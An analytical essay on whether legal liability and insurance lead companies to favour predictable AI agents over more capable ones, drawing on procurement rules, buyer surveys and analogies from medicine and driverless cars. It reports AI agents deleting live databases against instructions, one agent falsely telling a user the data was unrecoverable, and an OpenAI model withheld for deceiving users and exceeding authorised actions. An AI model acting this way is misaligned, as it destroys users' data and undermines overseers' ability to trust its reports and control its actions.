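Suppose a bank wants an agent to decide disputes over card payments. It collects a large sample of past disputes, runs each one ten times, and requires an agent to be correct in all ten runs on at least 85% of them. Two agents apply:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes it always decides correctly | 88% | 80% |
| Success rate on the remaining disputes | 10% | 70% |
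| Average accuracy | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Disputes correct in all ten runs | 88.0% | 80.6% |

The newer agent is more capable on average, but it falls below the consistency floor. If the bank had instead weighted average accuracy at 70% and consistency at 30%, the newer agent would have won by 90.0 to 88.8. With a floor, extra accuracy can't make up for poor consistency.

Whether the floor helps the bank depends on how it handles the difficult disputes. At 10,000 disputes a year and $100 per error, the older agent's mistakes would cost $108,000 and the newer agent's $60,000, so the floor would cost the bank $48,000. But if the bank can recognise the difficult disputes in advance and send them to staff for $15 each, it would spend $18,000 with the older agent and $30,000 with the newer one, so the floor would save it $12,000.

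The result depends on how high the floor is. At 80%, both agents would pass and the bank could choose the more accurate one, while at 90% neither would pass. The floor is best set before testing, because a manager who had seen the results could choose a number that made their preferred agent win. The sample also has to be large, because with only 200 disputes the older agent would miss the 85% floor by chance nearly one time in ten.

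Minimum reliability requirements won't always work against capability. Of the six desktop agents that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared, only the most capable, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, would meet a requirement to complete at least 50% of tasks in all three runs.

However, requiring a minimum score on the wrong metric can favour a weaker model. If a buyer required an outcome consistency of at least 0.8 on the GAIA benchmark, it would reject GPT-5.5 and accept the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, which meets the requirement because it fails consistently. To avoid this, a buyer should count only repeated successes or also set a minimum accuracy.

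### Politics, security and liability

Liability explains little of what the federal rules require. People can generally sue the US government only where it has consented, so a federal agency has less reason than an airline to fear claims over an agent's mistakes. The GSA clause also limits the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the order's value if the government ends the order because of the contractor's failings.

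Data security was a more obvious motive than predictable behaviour. GSA described its June draft as a clause on the "basic safeguarding of data". Some of the final terms, such as the permanent deletion of government data when a contract ends, have little to do with how a model behaves.

Politics also played a part. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included a definition of "American AI Systems". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA released it after the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic. The timing is only weak evidence that the two are connected, since M-25-22 had called for regular testing almost a year earlier. Will reports that the final clause drops most of the language about ideology and instead requires reasonable efforts to make models accurate and open about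 uncertainty.

Software companies resisted stricter rules through their trade group, BSA, which asked GSA to favour "disclosure and customer responsibility over rule-based compliance". Disclosure is cheaper for a vendor, but it leaves the buyer to find out whether the model behaves as documented.

### Private contracts

Private contracts would be better evidence about liability, because a company that deploys a model usually bears the losses the model causes. Most of these contracts are confidential, so it is hard to know how often buyers demand consistency. Much of the public material is advice. Zava, for example, urges companies to copy the federal overlap period and compare the old and new models on the same cases, looking at failed tasks, delays and cost.

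Advance notice exists in the private market. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. But a fixed version protects a company only until the provider retires it, and notice is useful only to a company that has its own tests. OpenAI planned to close its Evals testing service on the same day, so a company that relied on it might have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a new model.

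Some buyers also ask suppliers for a certification or for the proof of insurance that CSIS described. A standard certificate of insurance lists a supplier's policies and their limits but usually not their exclusions, so an airline could accept one from a supplier whose policy excludes every AI loss. To rule this out, the airline would have to ask for cover that names AI and then read the policy. Even then, it would know only that an insurer had agreed to pay for some of the agent's mistakes.

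AIUC-1 certification involves tests, but the buyer may see only the certificate. A buyer that wants an AI agent to handle refunds consistently would do better to ask for the results of repeated runs on requests like those its customers make, and for the right to repeat those tests before each new version goes live.

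## How do companies choose and restrict the models they deploy?

Few AI contracts are public, so surveys of buyers and studies of deployed agents are better evidence of what companies do. Most companies seem to buy highly capable models and then limit what those models can do. The limits make the whole system more predictable and often less capable, but companies would have good reason to impose them even if nobody could sue.

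### What buyers say they want

Investment firms run many of the surveys of model selection, and some own shares in the companies they ask about. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked organisations in 2024 why they switched to a new language model. Willison (2024) quotes the most common answers: security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). These differences are too small to support a ranking, and "security and safety" could cover different concerns, from data leaks to harmful answers.

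Menlo surveyed more than 150 technical leaders in 2025. Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) reported that spending was moving to a few high-performing closed models, which are not available to download. Menlo's announcement, published in National Law Review as *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, concluded that "performance dictates vendor choice".

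The survey result most favourable to predictability comes from another investor, ICONIQ. In its *2026 State of AI*, companies that build AI products ranked "model reliability and accuracy" first and cost second. But a buyer who wants fewer errors and a buyer who wants the same answer every time would both choose that category, so the ranking doesn't separate demand for accuracy from demand for predictability.

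Legal liability isn't among the leading reasons in any of these results. It could still matter indirectly, since a manager who worries about lawsuits might well choose "security and safety" or "accuracy".

### What they buy

Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at large companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, found that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports that Menlo's 2025 survey had put Anthropic first, with 32% of usage, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%.

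Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, so each investor found that a company it had invested in was leading the market. Both results could be correct, because Menlo estimated each provider's share of usage and included successful AI start-ups, while Wang and colleagues counted how many large companies used each provider at all. A company that sends 90% of its requests to Claude and 10% to OpenAI's models counts once for each provider in Wang and colleagues' survey. They also warn that their sample of executives was not random and may favour companies with more AI experience.

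Both surveys found that capability attracts customers. Menlo dated Anthropic's rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and executives in the later survey attributed Anthropic's lead in software development and data analysis to rapid improvements. Wang and colleagues report that where closed models cost more than open ones, the difference in capability justified the price.

But 65% of the companies preferred an established supplier's product when one was available, because of trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. This could lead a company to accept a less capable product. Companies might trust a supplier partly because they expect its product to behave consistently, but they might equally trust it to stay in business.

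Many companies don't choose a model because they buy finished applications, and the vendor usually chooses the model inside. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimates that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on finished applications. An airline that buys a ready-made refund agent may care a great deal about consistency but can get a steadier model only by changing vendors. Any pressure from liability then reaches the model's provider only through the vendor.

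ICONIQ reports that many companies send most of their work to smaller or specially trained models and only the complex tasks to the most capable ones. The main motive appears to be cost. For example, an airline might use a cheap model to sort incoming messages and an expensive one to decide difficult refunds. Builders in ICONIQ's survey used about 3.1 model providers on average.

### How quickly they upgrade

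Buyers who valued steadiness above capability would be slow to adopt new models. Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's customers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, while 46% of OpenAI's had GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro. This doesn't show that Anthropic's customers upgrade faster, because Sonnet 4.5 had been available for four months when the results appeared and GPT-5.2 for only seven weeks. Nearly half of OpenAI's large customers had adopted a new model within those seven weeks, which is quick. However, a company counts as an adopter even if it uses the new model for one minor task and an old one for everything else.

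Some customers kept older OpenAI models because these "work well enough", and Wang and colleagues say switching is becoming more expensive. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why. Teams build their instructions, software and tests around one model's behaviour, and a newer model can break them. One team had to keep old models running alongside the newer ones. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with working agents between April and November 2025 and surveyed 306 practitioners, who gave details of 86 agents in production or pilot use.

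A company can delay an upgrade because of the cost of switching, even if it has no general preference for predictable models. Suppose an airline's refund agent makes 1,000 errors a year, each costing $100, and a new model would make 600. Upgrading would save $40,000 a year. If rewriting and retesting the agent costs $60,000, the upgrade would take 18 months to pay for itself, and another model will probably be available by then.

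Liability could lead the airline to buy the more capable model sooner. If legal claims raised the cost of an error to $300, the new model would save $120,000 a year and pay for itself in six months. Liability would slow the upgrade only if the airline feared that the new model had a rare, expensive fault that years of use had largely ruled out in the old one.

Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as sold, without fine-tuning them (training them further on a company's own examples). Fine-tuning can improve performance on a specialised task, but a company has to repeat the work when the underlying model changes. Avoiding it made it easier for these teams to move to new models, which is some evidence against the idea that they wanted to keep one steady model for as long as possible.

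### How they restrict agents

Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, and ten named models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which were among the strongest at the time. According to Pan and colleagues, engineers tested the most powerful models they could get and chose based on how well each did on their own task. The cost of running a model was negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time it saved.

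The same teams gave these models little freedom. Sixteen of the 20 agents followed a workflow people had laid out in advance. One agent, which helped clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. It could decide how to do each step but couldn't change the order. Only one agent explored freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment with strict checks on its work.

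In the survey, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Companies also limited agents' permissions. Some agents could read live systems but not change them, and some had the same access rights as the employee using them.

Limiting how many steps an agent takes between checks reduces the work it must repeat after an error. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the agent has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right. It will then complete the whole task correctly only 36% of the time. If staff check the work at the end and restart the task whenever they find an error, the agent will need about 137 steps on average. If they check every ten steps and repeat only the faulty block, it will need about 61, but staff will have to do roughly six short reviews instead of two or three long ones.

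A better model reduces the benefit. At 99.5% per step, the agent would complete the task correctly 78% of the time and need about 64 steps with a single check at the end. Companies might therefore relax their limits as models improve. This follows from the interpretation in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which attributes the limits to models not yet being reliable enough to work alone for long. Pan and colleagues are less sure that the limits are temporary and think human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice. Agents can now do much longer tasks than they could in 2025, so the ten-step figure may already be out of date.

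Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations "deliberately trade capability for controllability". Their evidence supports this for the system as a whole, but much less for the choice of model. A company that stops Claude Opus after ten steps gives up some of what the model could do, but it still buys the most capable model from Anthropic.

The study has some important weaknesses. The researchers found teams partly through their own contacts and AI events, and only 60 respondents answered the question about steps. They also studied agents that had already reached real users, so they would mostly have missed companies that gave an erratic agent too much freedom and then abandoned it, and companies that rejected agents altogether because of legal risk.

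### Salesforce's move towards fixed steps

Businesses use Salesforce's Agentforce to build agents for work such as customer service. In October 2025, Salesforce was promoting Agent Script, a new language for the product in which customers write out steps that an agent must follow. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) quotes the company's promise of "more determinism and more control".

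Two months later, the news site The Information reported that Salesforce was turning to simple rule-based automation and limiting generative AI in some uses. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions.

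According to Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Salesforce called this account an oversimplification. Agent Script partly supports the company's objection, because it still uses a language model where a task needs judgement. But Salesforce doesn't deny the inconsistency. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes an internal agent that was supposed to quiz sales staff about new products but drifted from that purpose as people talked to it.

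Salesforce tells software architects that language models can produce different results from the same input. It considers this acceptable in many conversations but not in a loan approval, an inventory transfer or a patient triage process, where a business may need to audit and reproduce what happened.

These examples suggest more than one motive. American lenders generally have to tell applicants why they refused credit, which gives them a legal reason to want reproducible decisions. Salesforce recommends the same fixed steps for inventory transfers. Errors in these transfers rarely harm anyone outside the company, but a company that sends 500 boxes to the wrong warehouse loses money even if nobody sues.

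Salesforce's *Agent Script* promises that important workflows will follow "the exact same steps every single time", but those steps can still produce wrong results. Suppose an airline's script has the model read a passenger's message and choose a fare type, after which ordinary code applies the fare rules and pays the refund. The code can't invent a refund policy the way Air Canada's chatbot did. But if the model misreads 2% of messages, the code will apply the wrong rule to those passengers.

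The script also gives up some capability, because staff have to handle any request that doesn't fit one of its categories. Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's chief legal officer, acknowledged a similar trade-off when he told an audience that trying to eliminate hallucinations completely might also remove some creativity. His interest in the subject is weak evidence of a legal motive, because the three shortcomings he listed, inaccuracy, irrelevance and a lack of creativity, would bother a customer who had never thought about liability.

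### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives while Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was using it to build an application. He had told the agent to make no further changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and offered a refund. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically and promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

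The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026, described earlier, affected more people. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that car rental firms use the company's software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and that some cannot operate without it. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of chaos. The deletion also removed the backups on the same storage volume.

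The cloud host, Railway, later restored the lost files, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Particle News reports that until then, rental firms lacked access to recent reservations and customer records, and PocketOS staff rebuilt what they could from payment receipts and emails. The harm therefore fell mainly on PocketOS and its customers, in lost time and disrupted bookings. None of the suppliers involved appears to have announced compensation.

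Railway then changed its system to keep deleted volumes for 48 hours and let customers undo a deletion immediately. This protects customers from mistaken deletions by engineers or by any agent, predictable or not. Replit's separation of databases similarly protects live data, and neither change involves the choice of model.

Neither incident appears to have led to a lawsuit. Crane's account of the deletion went viral, and Railway would have lost business if other customers had concluded that an agent could erase their backups in seconds. Fear of losing customers explains the change more simply than fear of damages, although Railway may also have wanted to avoid future claims.

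### Liability or ordinary losses?

Companies mostly deploy agents to save time, and fixing an agent's mistakes uses up that time. That alone could explain many of the restrictions. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% of practitioners gave top priority to core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and scalability. Only 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

This is fair evidence against liability as the main cause, but most respondents build agents. An engineer may require human approval for a payment because the legal department insisted on it, then describe the approval step as a way to make the agent reliable. A survey of company lawyers would probably rank legal risk higher.

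Agents that serve a company's own staff are a useful comparison because their mistakes are less likely to lead to claims from outsiders. They made up 52% of the surveyed agents. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often started with such agents because errors did less damage and experts were nearby to catch them. The teams restricted agents that dealt with outsiders particularly tightly, for example by fixing the sequence of actions and requiring human approval at critical steps. Either liability or the fear of annoying customers would produce this pattern.

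An airline's refund rules could help show whether it restricts its AI agent to avoid liability or to protect its own money. If the agent overpays a passenger by $400, the airline loses $400 and nobody sues. If the agent wrongly refuses a $400 refund, the passenger may bring a claim, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada. An airline that requires human approval for large payments but not for large refusals is protecting its own money. Liability would be a better explanation if the airline checked refusals more carefully than payments, especially when the passenger was unlikely to fly with it again and it had little future business to lose.

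Insurance renewals could provide evidence on a larger scale. Suppose an insurer adds an AI exclusion to every general liability policy at renewal. A company that renews in January will lose its AI cover six months before a similar company that renews in July. Researchers could compare the two over those six months to see whether the first company changed its model, reduced its agents' permissions or added approval steps. The comparison would be less useful if the insurer added exclusions only for companies it considered reckless.

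Researchers could also run an experiment in which buyers choose between an agent with 94% accuracy whose errors are random and one with 90% accuracy whose errors all involve a known type of request. Half the buyers would learn that the vendor pays any legal claims, and the other half that they must pay them themselves. All other losses would be the same. If the second group chose the 90% agent much more often, liability would be the reason. The surveys by Menlo, ICONIQ and Andreessen Horowitz can't show this effect, because they cover buyers' reasons and purchases without varying who pays.

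### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

A provider can also give up capability by not releasing a model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help.

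OpenAI shelved its newest model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release safely and was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, continuing without permission and sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

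In this case OpenAI, a leading provider, clearly put better behaviour ahead of capability, at least for a time. But its published reasons fit a concern about average harm just as well as a concern about variance, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI values low variance in particular. The two concerns are different, because a model that deceived users on exactly 5% of tasks every week would be perfectly predictable and still unacceptable.

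Both faults would also weaken the restrictions that deployers rely on. If an airline tells its agent to ask before paying more than $200, the instruction protects the airline only if the agent stops and asks. If staff review the agent's own summary of its work, the review is reliable only if the summary is true. A provider whose customers depend on approvals and reports therefore has a commercial reason to treat these faults as more serious than an equal number of ordinary mistakes. Limits that ordinary software enforces, such as a payment system that rejects anything above $200, would still hold. OpenAI does not rely on training alone either, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside alignment.

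Liability might have contributed to the decision. The Federal Trade Commission had begun its investigation of AI companies that summer, and reports of agents escaping control had made lawsuits more likely. But Jain's stated reasons were about safety, and NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the decision within a wider push to slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures catch up. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not make it.

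Internal documents showing that OpenAI weighed the model's legal risks would be good evidence that liability played a part. So would evidence that OpenAI repeatedly raised its standards after court rulings against AI companies, even without new incidents.

OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited only a month or two for a stronger model. A company without a successor so close to release would have given up much more by making the same decision.

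## Has liability favoured predictability in other technologies?

Medical devices, anaesthesia, cybersecurity and self-driving cars have longer records of lawsuits and insurance claims than AI agents. In some of these fields, liability or the fear of accidents clearly changed what companies built or how professionals worked. Most changes lowered average harm or added safeguards, and in a few cases liability kept new products off the market.

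### Radiation scanners after a scare

In October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned hospitals that a Los Angeles medical centre had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. This happened after staff changed a scanner's settings to get a better view of blood flow. The New York Times then published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years.

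*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) tests whether the scare changed what manufacturers invented. It compares eight patent categories that concern radiation risk, such as shielding and exposure control, with 132 other categories for the same kinds of machine. From 2010, each risk-reducing category gained about 1.78 patents a year relative to the others, roughly doubling the 1.63 or so it would otherwise have had. The increase was smaller, between 36% and 87%, in comparisons with other kinds of medical device, so part of the doubling may reflect manufacturers cutting back on their other radiation research.

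The new features for CT scanners were of two kinds. The first was cheap safeguards, such as an alert when the dose exceeded a set threshold. The second was iterative reconstruction, a method of computing the image that can cut the dose by up to 90%. Manufacturers had shelved it in the 1970s because it took 45 minutes to produce an image that the usual method produced in 30 seconds. Faster computers made it practical, but it was still slower than the usual method and gave worse images for some purposes, and radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to it.

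Hospitals that adopted iterative reconstruction gave up some capability for safety, which is one of the clearest examples of the trade that liability is supposed to encourage. But the safety gain was mainly a lower dose for every patient, which reduced average harm rather than rare, severe errors. The alerts did target those errors, without making the images any worse. They are more like a cap on the refunds an airline agent can give than a switch to a steadier agent.

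Liability law didn't change during this period either, and the FDA found that the manufacturers had broken no rules. Hospitals may have bought safer scanners because they feared lawsuits, or because patients and doctors were worried. The number of high-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to other scans.

### When doctors had less to fear

Changes in the law are better evidence about liability itself. Some US states have capped the damages that patients can win for pain and suffering, which reduces doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. In *Punishing Robots* (2019), Galasso and Luo report that these caps were associated with an average fall of 15% in medical device patents between 1985 and 2005. The fall was largest in the fields where patients sued most often.

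This result matters for AI because doctors use devices that other companies make, just as an airline uses a provider's AI model. If doctors who feared lawsuits less also bought less monitoring equipment, liability pressure on a technology's users must reach its makers. The highest-quality patents were unaffected, however, so the lost inventions may not have been very important.

Galasso and Luo explain the effect with a simple model. A company's incentive to develop a new product is

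(b_new − b_old) + (r_old − r_new) × H

Here b is the profit from a product before liability, r is the risk that it injures someone, and H is the expected liability cost of an injury. Suppose a new device would earn $3 million a year more than the old one but cause ten injuries a year instead of six. If each injury costs the company $500,000, the new device is worth $1 million a year more than the old one, but if each costs $1 million, the new device is worth $1 million a year less and the company should keep the old one.

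The formula has no term for variance. It predicts that higher liability will steer research towards products that injure fewer people on average, whether or not their failures are predictable.

Very high liability may discourage research altogether. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers' expected liability insurance costs with their spending on research and development between 1980 and 1984. Where liability costs were low or moderate, companies with higher costs spent more on research. The average level of liability costs was associated with about 15% more research spending relative to sales. Where liability costs were very high, companies with higher costs spent less on research.

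These are correlations, and companies that sell novel products might have both large research budgets and large liability costs. Viscusi adds in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs relative to sales. He suggests that courts dislike new technology, which is possible, but new products may also be more dangerous at first.

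### The suppliers who left

Vitek, a leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed and patients sued. The patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied a raw material for the implants. DuPont won every case, but the lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, compared with the few thousand dollars in revenue it had received from the implants.

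DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured the effect on implants that had nothing to do with the original lawsuits, such as heart valves. Patents for these fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so a drop in patients' interest in implants is a less likely explanation.

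In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from most of this liability, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the cost of any injuries those devices would have caused.

They think something similar could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply many small ones. A model provider that earned $60,000 a year from medical start-ups and feared a $40 million lawsuit might ban medical uses instead of building a more predictable model for them.

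### Lawsuits and new versions

Lawsuits can also delay improvements to the product that caused the harm. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered from around the second year after the lawsuits ended. Applications from competitors selling the same type of device also fell, by about half as much.

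The companies being sued probably delayed redesigns partly because a plaintiff's lawyer can present a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. They did not delay changes to their other products, and they filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. If AI providers became equally cautious about changing their models, customers would see fewer changes between versions, but known faults would also remain for longer.

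The devices they introduced during and after litigation do appear to have been safer. A smaller share of the problems reported with them involved injury or death. But the researchers could not calculate injuries per use because nobody had data on how often doctors used each device.

The same study shows that liability depends heavily on what outsiders can observe. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let makers of some medical devices report problems in bulk and kept those 5.8 million reports out of its public database. A company with more public reports was more likely to face lawsuits, but additional hidden reports made no difference because lawyers could not use them to find clients. An airline's logs of its AI agent are just as private, so the agent could make the same mistake thousands of times before anyone outside the airline noticed the pattern.

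### Anaesthesia and the 20% discount

Anaesthesia is often cited as a profession that insurers made safer. In the mid-1980s some insurers charged American anaesthetists premiums five times as high as those for doctors in the lowest-risk group. Anaesthetists and insurers began studying closed claims (those already settled or decided) to find out what had gone wrong. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1990) examined 1,541 of them and found that about a third involved breathing problems, and that better monitoring could have prevented most of these.

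Two devices could provide that monitoring. A pulse oximeter measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, and a capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in their breath, which shows whether a breathing tube is in the right place. Harvard's hospitals began developing standards for anaesthesia in 1985, based partly on 13 years of losses, according to *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, an article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national monitoring standards in 1986.

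Insurers then began to offer premium discounts to doctors who followed the standards. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) lists discounts mostly between 15% and 25%, including 20% in Alabama and 25% in Kansas. A Texas insurer started at 6% in 1987 and later raised its discount to 25%.

Massachusetts went furthest. By July 1990, its state-controlled insurer had cut premiums for participating anaesthetists from five times the rate for the lowest-risk doctors to three times, and took another 20% off. A participant's annual premium for one common type of policy fell from $24,268 to about $13,800, even though the lowest-risk rate had risen.

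The insurer had received six to eight claims a year for injuries caused by lack of oxygen. It received none between January 1988 and March 1989, and two in the following eleven months, one of which it traced to faulty equipment. These numbers are small, and patients often sue years after an injury, so more claims from those years may have arrived later. The doctors who joined the programme may also have been more careful to begin with.

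The insurers could offer these discounts because they could check whether a doctor had the two monitors, and the Alabama insurer required doctors to document that they used them. They didn't have to measure how much a doctor's skill varied between operations. The closest equivalent for an airline would be a discount for logging every refund and requiring approval for refunds above $200. That would make the airline's losses more predictable without rewarding it for choosing a steadier model.

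### How much of the fall in deaths was due to insurance?

The US Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about two in 10,000 operations in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 or 300,000. That may be too optimistic, since Robert Lagasse (2002) found a rate of about one in 13,000 at the hospitals he studied. But most researchers agree that anaesthesia became much safer over the long run.

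Trout and colleagues say that the Closed Claims Project, which collected the claims that Caplan studied, helped to sharply reduce deaths. The claims probably helped doctors see which accidents they could prevent. It is harder to credit the discounts with this reduction, because Harvard's standards came before them. Turpin reports that claims also fell in Colorado, where an insurer published safety guidelines but didn't require doctors to follow them or offer a discount.

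Even the effect of the monitors is uncertain. John Eichhorn (1989) counted ten serious anaesthesia accidents in 757,000 operations on relatively healthy patients at Harvard's hospitals before the monitoring standards, and one in 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, the second group would have had about three accidents, so the drop to one could easily be chance. In a Danish trial, Jakob Moller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Many more episodes of low oxygen were detected in the patients who had one, but they did not have clearly fewer complications or deaths. Deaths from anaesthesia were already so rare that the trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

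Drugs, training and equipment also got better over the same years, so insurance probably explains only part of the improvement. It probably helped mostly through the information in insurers' claims files, though the price cuts may have persuaded some reluctant doctors to buy the monitors sooner.

### Why cyber insurance did less

Cyber insurers also hoped to make their customers safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that these insurers largely failed, and they expect insurers of generative AI to do no better.

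Cyber insurers knew much less about what caused losses. American companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. Even an insurer's own claims files often didn't show which safeguards had been in place, because the lawyers who oversaw investigations sometimes kept this out of the record in case a customer sued. Attackers also changed their methods. Insurers did not expect the sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many policyholders' premiums.

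The insurers also could not easily tell which customers were careful. They relied on questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up a safeguard such as encryption. More thorough checks risked driving customers to a competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. Trout and colleagues describe 25% discounts for excellent security, which is hard to reconcile with this pricing, but both may be true if few companies received the full discount.

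Nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded if insurers had required nothing. The evidence that premiums failed to reward good security is therefore stronger than the evidence that insurers' requirements had no effect on losses.

AI agents resemble both cases. An airline's refund agent does the same narrow job thousands of times and leaves a record each time, so insurers could in principle learn from its mistakes as they learned from anaesthesia claims. But companies don't generally have to report those mistakes, and fraudsters will try to cause more of them. Harvard could use 13 years of losses because patients' need for oxygen stayed the same, whereas no AI model stays in service nearly that long. Pooled claims would therefore be more useful for choosing safeguards than for ranking models.

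### Driverless cars and insurance by the mile

Car insurance is the closest example of insurers assessing a machine's behaviour directly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers. The study (Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) covered 25.3 million driverless miles and used a human benchmark built from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, adjusted for the areas where Waymo operates.

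| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% fewer |

Even allowing for the small number of claims, Waymo's true rate of injury claims was probably at least 70% below the benchmark. Waymo employees helped write the study, which is a reason for some caution, but the company does not control whether an injured person makes a claim.

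The study measures average harm and provides little evidence about rare disasters. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, and human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over the distance studied. Driverless cars can also share a defect. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some of them hit gates and chains. Those collisions were minor, but an insurer would have to consider the harm a worse fault could cause if it affected every car at once.

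The American insurer Lemonade used this kind of evidence to set its prices. In January 2026 it announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much per mile when the car's Full Self-Driving software was on. The software steers and brakes, but a person has to supervise it. If the ordinary rate were 10 cents a mile, an owner who drove 10,000 miles a year and used the software for half of them would pay about $750 instead of $1,000.

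Airlines can't yet get this type of discount for their refund agents. Lemonade receives data from the car showing whether the person or the software was driving, and it charges the customer less when the software drives. However, drivers may turn the software on mainly on easy roads, where they would have had fewer accidents anyway, and the supervising driver also prevents some crashes. The lower price may therefore reflect the road and the person as well as the software, and Lemonade may have accepted a thin profit to attract Tesla owners. The discount also doesn't specifically reward low variance.

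Insurers can price driving this way because miles are a fairly good unit of exposure. A mile driven in Phoenix this year resembles one driven there last year, crashes are hard to hide, and insurers already know how often people crash. Schwarcz and Wolff similarly think insurers could model self-driving crashes much more easily than most harms from generative AI.

Language models have no standard unit of use comparable to the mile, because a user might ask for a spelling correction in one request and a change to a live database in the next. Errors can also go unnoticed. If a model gives a passenger the wrong fare rule, the passenger may never find out. An airline could count wrong decisions per 10,000 refund requests, but it would also need to know its staff's error rate on the same task, which many companies have probably never measured. The result would not apply to an agent that books flights.

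Waymo also has more reason to improve its software than a model provider protected by a liability cap, because it runs the taxi service as well and bears the cost of claims itself.

### How jurors and judges treat unusual choices

In medicine, liability might favour predictability by protecting doctors who do what other doctors do. A doctor who harms a patient by departing from standard care usually has more to justify than one who followed it, even if the unusual treatment was better on average. AI complicates this because it can recommend the unusual treatment.

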